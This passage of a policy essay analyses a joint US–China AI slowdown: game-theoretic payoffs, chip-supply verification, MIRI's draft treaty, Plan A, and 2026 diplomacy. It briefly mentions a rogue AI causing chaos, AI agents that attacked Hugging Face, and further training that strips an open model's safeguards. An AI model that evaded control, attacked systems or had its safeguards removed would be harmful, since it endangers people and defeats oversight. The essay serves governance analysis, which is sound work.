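If the new chip controls halved the speed of Chinese labs, as Moonshot expects for itself, American companies could also work at half speed without losing any of their lead. A one-year halt would then shorten their lead by six months. Tighter controls would make an American slowdown safer, but only if they slowed all the leading Chinese labs, not just those that relied most on foreign data centres.

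If American companies kept buying chips during the slowdown, they would also come out of it with far more compute than their competitors, so they could probably retake a lead they had lost. But if AI was doing most of the research by the time China caught up, Chinese labs might pull ahead before the American companies could use their extra chips.

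## Whether the United States and China could slow down together

An American slowdown would be much safer if China slowed down too. Treasury Secretary Bessent's objection to a pause assumes that China wouldn't. He could be right, either because the two governments don't want an agreement or because neither could tell whether the other was keeping it.

### What each government would have to believe

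A government should prefer a joint slowdown if the lower risk of catastrophe is worth more to it than any loss in its own chance of winning. Suppose that if both countries race, the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Slowing down together cuts that risk to 10%. Each country values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and its rival's success at v. If the agreement gives the United States a chance w of winning, the United States gains from it when

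0.9(w + (1 − w)v) > 0.8(0.8 + 0.2v)

and China gains when

0.9((1 − w) + wv) > 0.8(0.2 + 0.8v)

The table shows which values of w satisfy both conditions, and how the range changes if slowing down cuts the risk only to 19%.

| Risk of catastrophe after slowing down | Value of the rival's success (v) | American chance of winning that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 60–93% |
| 10% | 0 | 71–82% |
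| 19% | 0.5 | 78–81% |
| 19% | 0 | 79–80% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why belief in the danger matters. If both governments think a slowdown would halve the risk, they can agree on a wide range of deals, even if each considers the other's victory a disaster. If they think it would hardly help, they will accept only a deal that leaves their positions in the race almost exactly as they were, and no negotiator could write one that precisely. If only Washington sees the danger and v is 0.5, any deal between 60% and 81% would suit both sides, but Beijing could hold out for terms near 60%.

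The leading country would like a freeze that preserves its lead permanently. Salib expects China to refuse such terms because, with w close to 100%, it does better by racing. A freeze of several years would suit China better, because Huawei could improve its chips in the meantime. It would also stop American labs from extending their lead through self-improvement, though that matters only to a government that expects self-improvement to work. Astral Codex Ten described China's strategy in 2025 as "fast follow", accepting models one or two years behind the American ones and putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. It concluded, mostly from private conversations, that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence. A government with that view would see little reason to make concessions for a freeze.

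The Center for American Progress suggests a reason for China to cooperate that doesn't depend on superintelligence. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party probably trusts its control over Chinese labs and worries more about an American company rushing out a new model. If so, Beijing wants American caution more than its own, but it might accept some limits on Chinese labs in return for limits on American ones.

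The American president would also have to change his mind. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, as Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) notes. Even if both governments were worried, they would be in an assurance game, in which each would slow down only if it trusted the other to do the same.

### How inspectors could use the chip supply chain

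Verification is possible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and very few factories can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into finding existing chips, tracking new ones and checking what all the chips are doing. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave TSMC's factories and follow them to their data centres. To find older chips, governments would compare sales records, compulsory declarations and electricity use, and use information from spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

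Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. At first this would probably require inspectors on site. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of the checking. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that reports its use directly to an international agency as well as to whoever is responsible for the hardware.

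Satellites can find a large site but can't count what is inside, which is why Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger data centre was so uncertain. An inspector with access to the building could count it much more accurately.

### Chinese chips, hidden sites and released models

Chinese-made chips are harder to track because SMIC manufactures Huawei's processors inside China and no foreign company sees the production records. Inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories as well as to the data centres. This problem will grow as China makes more of its own chips. Scher and colleagues thought that secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but they warn that such facilities become more likely as governments come to see AI as a strategic weapon.

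Even very good tracking could miss a lot of compute. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint slowdown, aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had at least 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The untracked 1.5% would then be about 180,000, more than twice the central estimate for Horinger. If one government had all of them in one place, it could do a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 16 days. The same chips would be much less dangerous if they were spread among thousands of small owners.

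However, inspectors wouldn't have to catch a cheater at once. A secret project with 180,000 H100-equivalents would have about a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, so by Tadepalli's formula it would progress at about 35% of the normal speed. If China cheated from six months behind while American labs made no progress, it would need about 17 months to catch up, or about half that if it started three months behind. If the United States cheated, it would begin extending its lead immediately. China therefore has more to fear from undetected cheating and more reason to insist on strict inspections.

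An agreement would also come too late for open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people who have already downloaded them can train them further. Scher and colleagues propose limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s, the largest group their agreement would leave unmonitored, could perform that many operations in about six months. That would not be enough to build a new frontier model, but it could remove an existing model's safeguards or improve it at a particular task such as hacking.

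### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They want to halt progress for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, possibly decades. Their draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
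| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if inspectors from both the United States and China approve it in writing at the site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few private individuals. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, sixteen of these chips would need five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. Some 2025 models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

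A limit on training would not stay effective without a limit on research. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in about four years a legal run could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, it would take two and a half years. The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence and allows approved training runs to use only methods on an official list. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because AI systems do a growing share of the research and inspectors can't interview them in the same way.

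The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. A technical body could lower a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it. If a new method suddenly made small training runs dangerous, either country could therefore bring back the old limit after 30 days.

Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. A country that tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt the project. These threats are credible against a small country, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. If one of them cheated, the other would more likely leave the agreement and resume its own work.

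Scher and colleagues compare their limits with the START treaty of 1991, in which Washington and Moscow also set ceilings below what they already had, and each phased out more than four thousand warheads. START shows that rivals can accept such ceilings, but it took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Their comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less encouraging. That treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear powers, but it did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb. The world has survived those failures, but it might not survive a similar failure of an AI agreement if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe.

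Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak company secrets, and everyone would go without the benefits of better AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. They also wanted the halt to begin before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once such models exist, they write, governments have to control how people run them as well as how companies train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has reached this point, or nearly has, so a treaty signed today would need to go further than their draft.

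### Plan A and its fallback

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI keep improving, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up. In *AI 2040*, the group's scenario of what it thinks should happen, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI grows quickly in the early 2030s under joint regulation. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when models can match human geniuses, so that researchers can learn to make them safe. Companies then put millions of these systems to work.

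The deal would ban runaway self-improvement, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in the introduction to their interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. Large groups of chips would sit in audited data centres, and developers would publish their research so that nobody could keep a dangerous breakthrough secret. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a personal blog post, many companies and countries could also nearly catch up with the frontier.

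That last feature answers Salib's objection that China won't agree to stay in second place, but it requires a larger concession from the United States. In the example above with v = 0.5, suppose the agreement reduces the American chance of winning from 80% to 50%. The United States then gains only if slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below 4%. The AI Futures Project believes that a decade of careful development could reduce the risk that much, but a president who thinks the danger is small would expect to gain almost nothing from giving up the lead.

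Plan A is designed to make cheating unprofitable as well as visible. Each country would keep its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the deal could lose the chips it needed to exploit its advantage. A government would accept this only if it greatly trusted its rival or greatly feared AI. Officials would also have to decide whether a discrepancy in the records was a mistake or a sign of a secret project, and two suspicious governments could interpret the same evidence differently.

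A deal that waited for verification technology might also come too late. The technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes that nobody could build powerful AI on hardware inspectors can't trace until about ten years from the start. But the AI Futures Project also expects AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 if nobody slows down. Governments could begin with cruder measures, such as putting inspectors in the largest data centres and requiring all chips there to serve customers. These would miss small secret projects but would restrain the companies closest to the frontier.

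Lifland wants American companies to pause now. The pause would continue while the two governments negotiated either Plan A or the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed, the United States would turn to Plan B, in which its companies would cautiously resume work while the government tried to slow China down. Negotiators would have very little time, because an American pause during talks as slow as those over START would leave China far ahead.

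### The diplomacy of 2026

The actual talks have dealt with much smaller matters. After Trump and Xi met in May, the two governments planned a follow-up discussion of AI. Xi then gave some encouragement to people who wanted a serious discussion when he said countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up.

Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television published two principles for discussing AI with the United States, which observers widely took as Beijing's conditions. The first was that negotiators should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that any rules Washington proposed should apply equally to American companies. The broadcaster singled out Anthropic and asked why the United States did not investigate its own companies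 and require outside audits of them before asking China to restrict its models.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second condition, because state officials are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits. That is generous, since the audits start only in 2028 and the federal government keeps secret how it vets new models. The first condition is a reasonable basis for talks, but the two governments could easily disagree about what falls under it, because an AI that can find flaws in software is both a security threat and a product.

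Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set one up and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still called it AI.

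The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had defined which incidents would call for an alert. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

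Before Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This is close to Xi's language, so the governments at least agree on the wording. None of the commitments they announced in September limits how fast a company can develop AI. They could still be a first step, since Scher and colleagues also propose transparency and confidence-building before any limits.

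On 6 December Amodei wrote that the United States should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances were "very low", especially for a lasting pause, but added that "we should try". He still hoped to gain at least an extra year or two for safety research, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). As the head of an American lab, he gives up little by supporting a pause he doesn't expect to happen.

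Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded by calling for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework "based on broad consensus" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). She did not accept or reject a pause. Her wording suggests that Beijing prefers talks among many countries to a deal between two. Such talks could make an agreement more legitimate but also much slower to reach. Her response was friendlier than the one in September, when China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's first essay.

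### Asking for cooperation while restricting chips

Amodei's September essay asked for a joint slowdown and tighter chip controls, including a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan reported. China cannot easily tell a safety measure from an attempt to stay ahead when the company proposing the slowdown and the controls also profits from weaker Chinese competitors.

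There is a good case for keeping the controls anyway. They protect the lead that would let American companies slow down if talks failed. They also give China something to gain from an agreement, since a government that can already buy all the chips it wants has less reason to admit inspectors. Both the draft agreement and *Keep the Future Human* would keep export controls but aim them at countries that refuse to join. Washington could offer to sell China chips for monitored data centres in exchange for inspections. The offer would appeal less to Beijing if it kept putting self-reliance first, as it did with the H200s this autumn.

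The controls also make verification harder. They encourage China to make its own chips, which would be harder for inspectors to count, and they give Chinese companies a reason to hide foreign ones. A company that declared smuggled chips to an inspector would be admitting it had bought them illegally, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty. Astral Codex Ten notes that chips that report their location would help monitor a pause and stop smuggling. Even if Beijing accepted the monitoring, it might object to these chips because they would help stop smuggling.

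So far the governments have avoided the conflict over export controls. Stanciuc reports that the alert proposal in September did not cover them. A hotline can work without an agreement on export controls, but for a joint slowdown the two countries would have to agree on how many chips each may own and what it may do with them.

Amodei's more realistic scenario, which he described on 6 December, needs no such settlement. Democracies would slow their own companies and use export controls and better security to hold China back. China would limit its own AI because it feared for the Communist Party's power. This could happen, since the party has good reason to fear an AI it can't control. But without inspections, American officials could not easily tell why a Chinese lab had released nothing new. The government might have restrained it, it might have run short of chips, or it might be keeping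 its best model secret.
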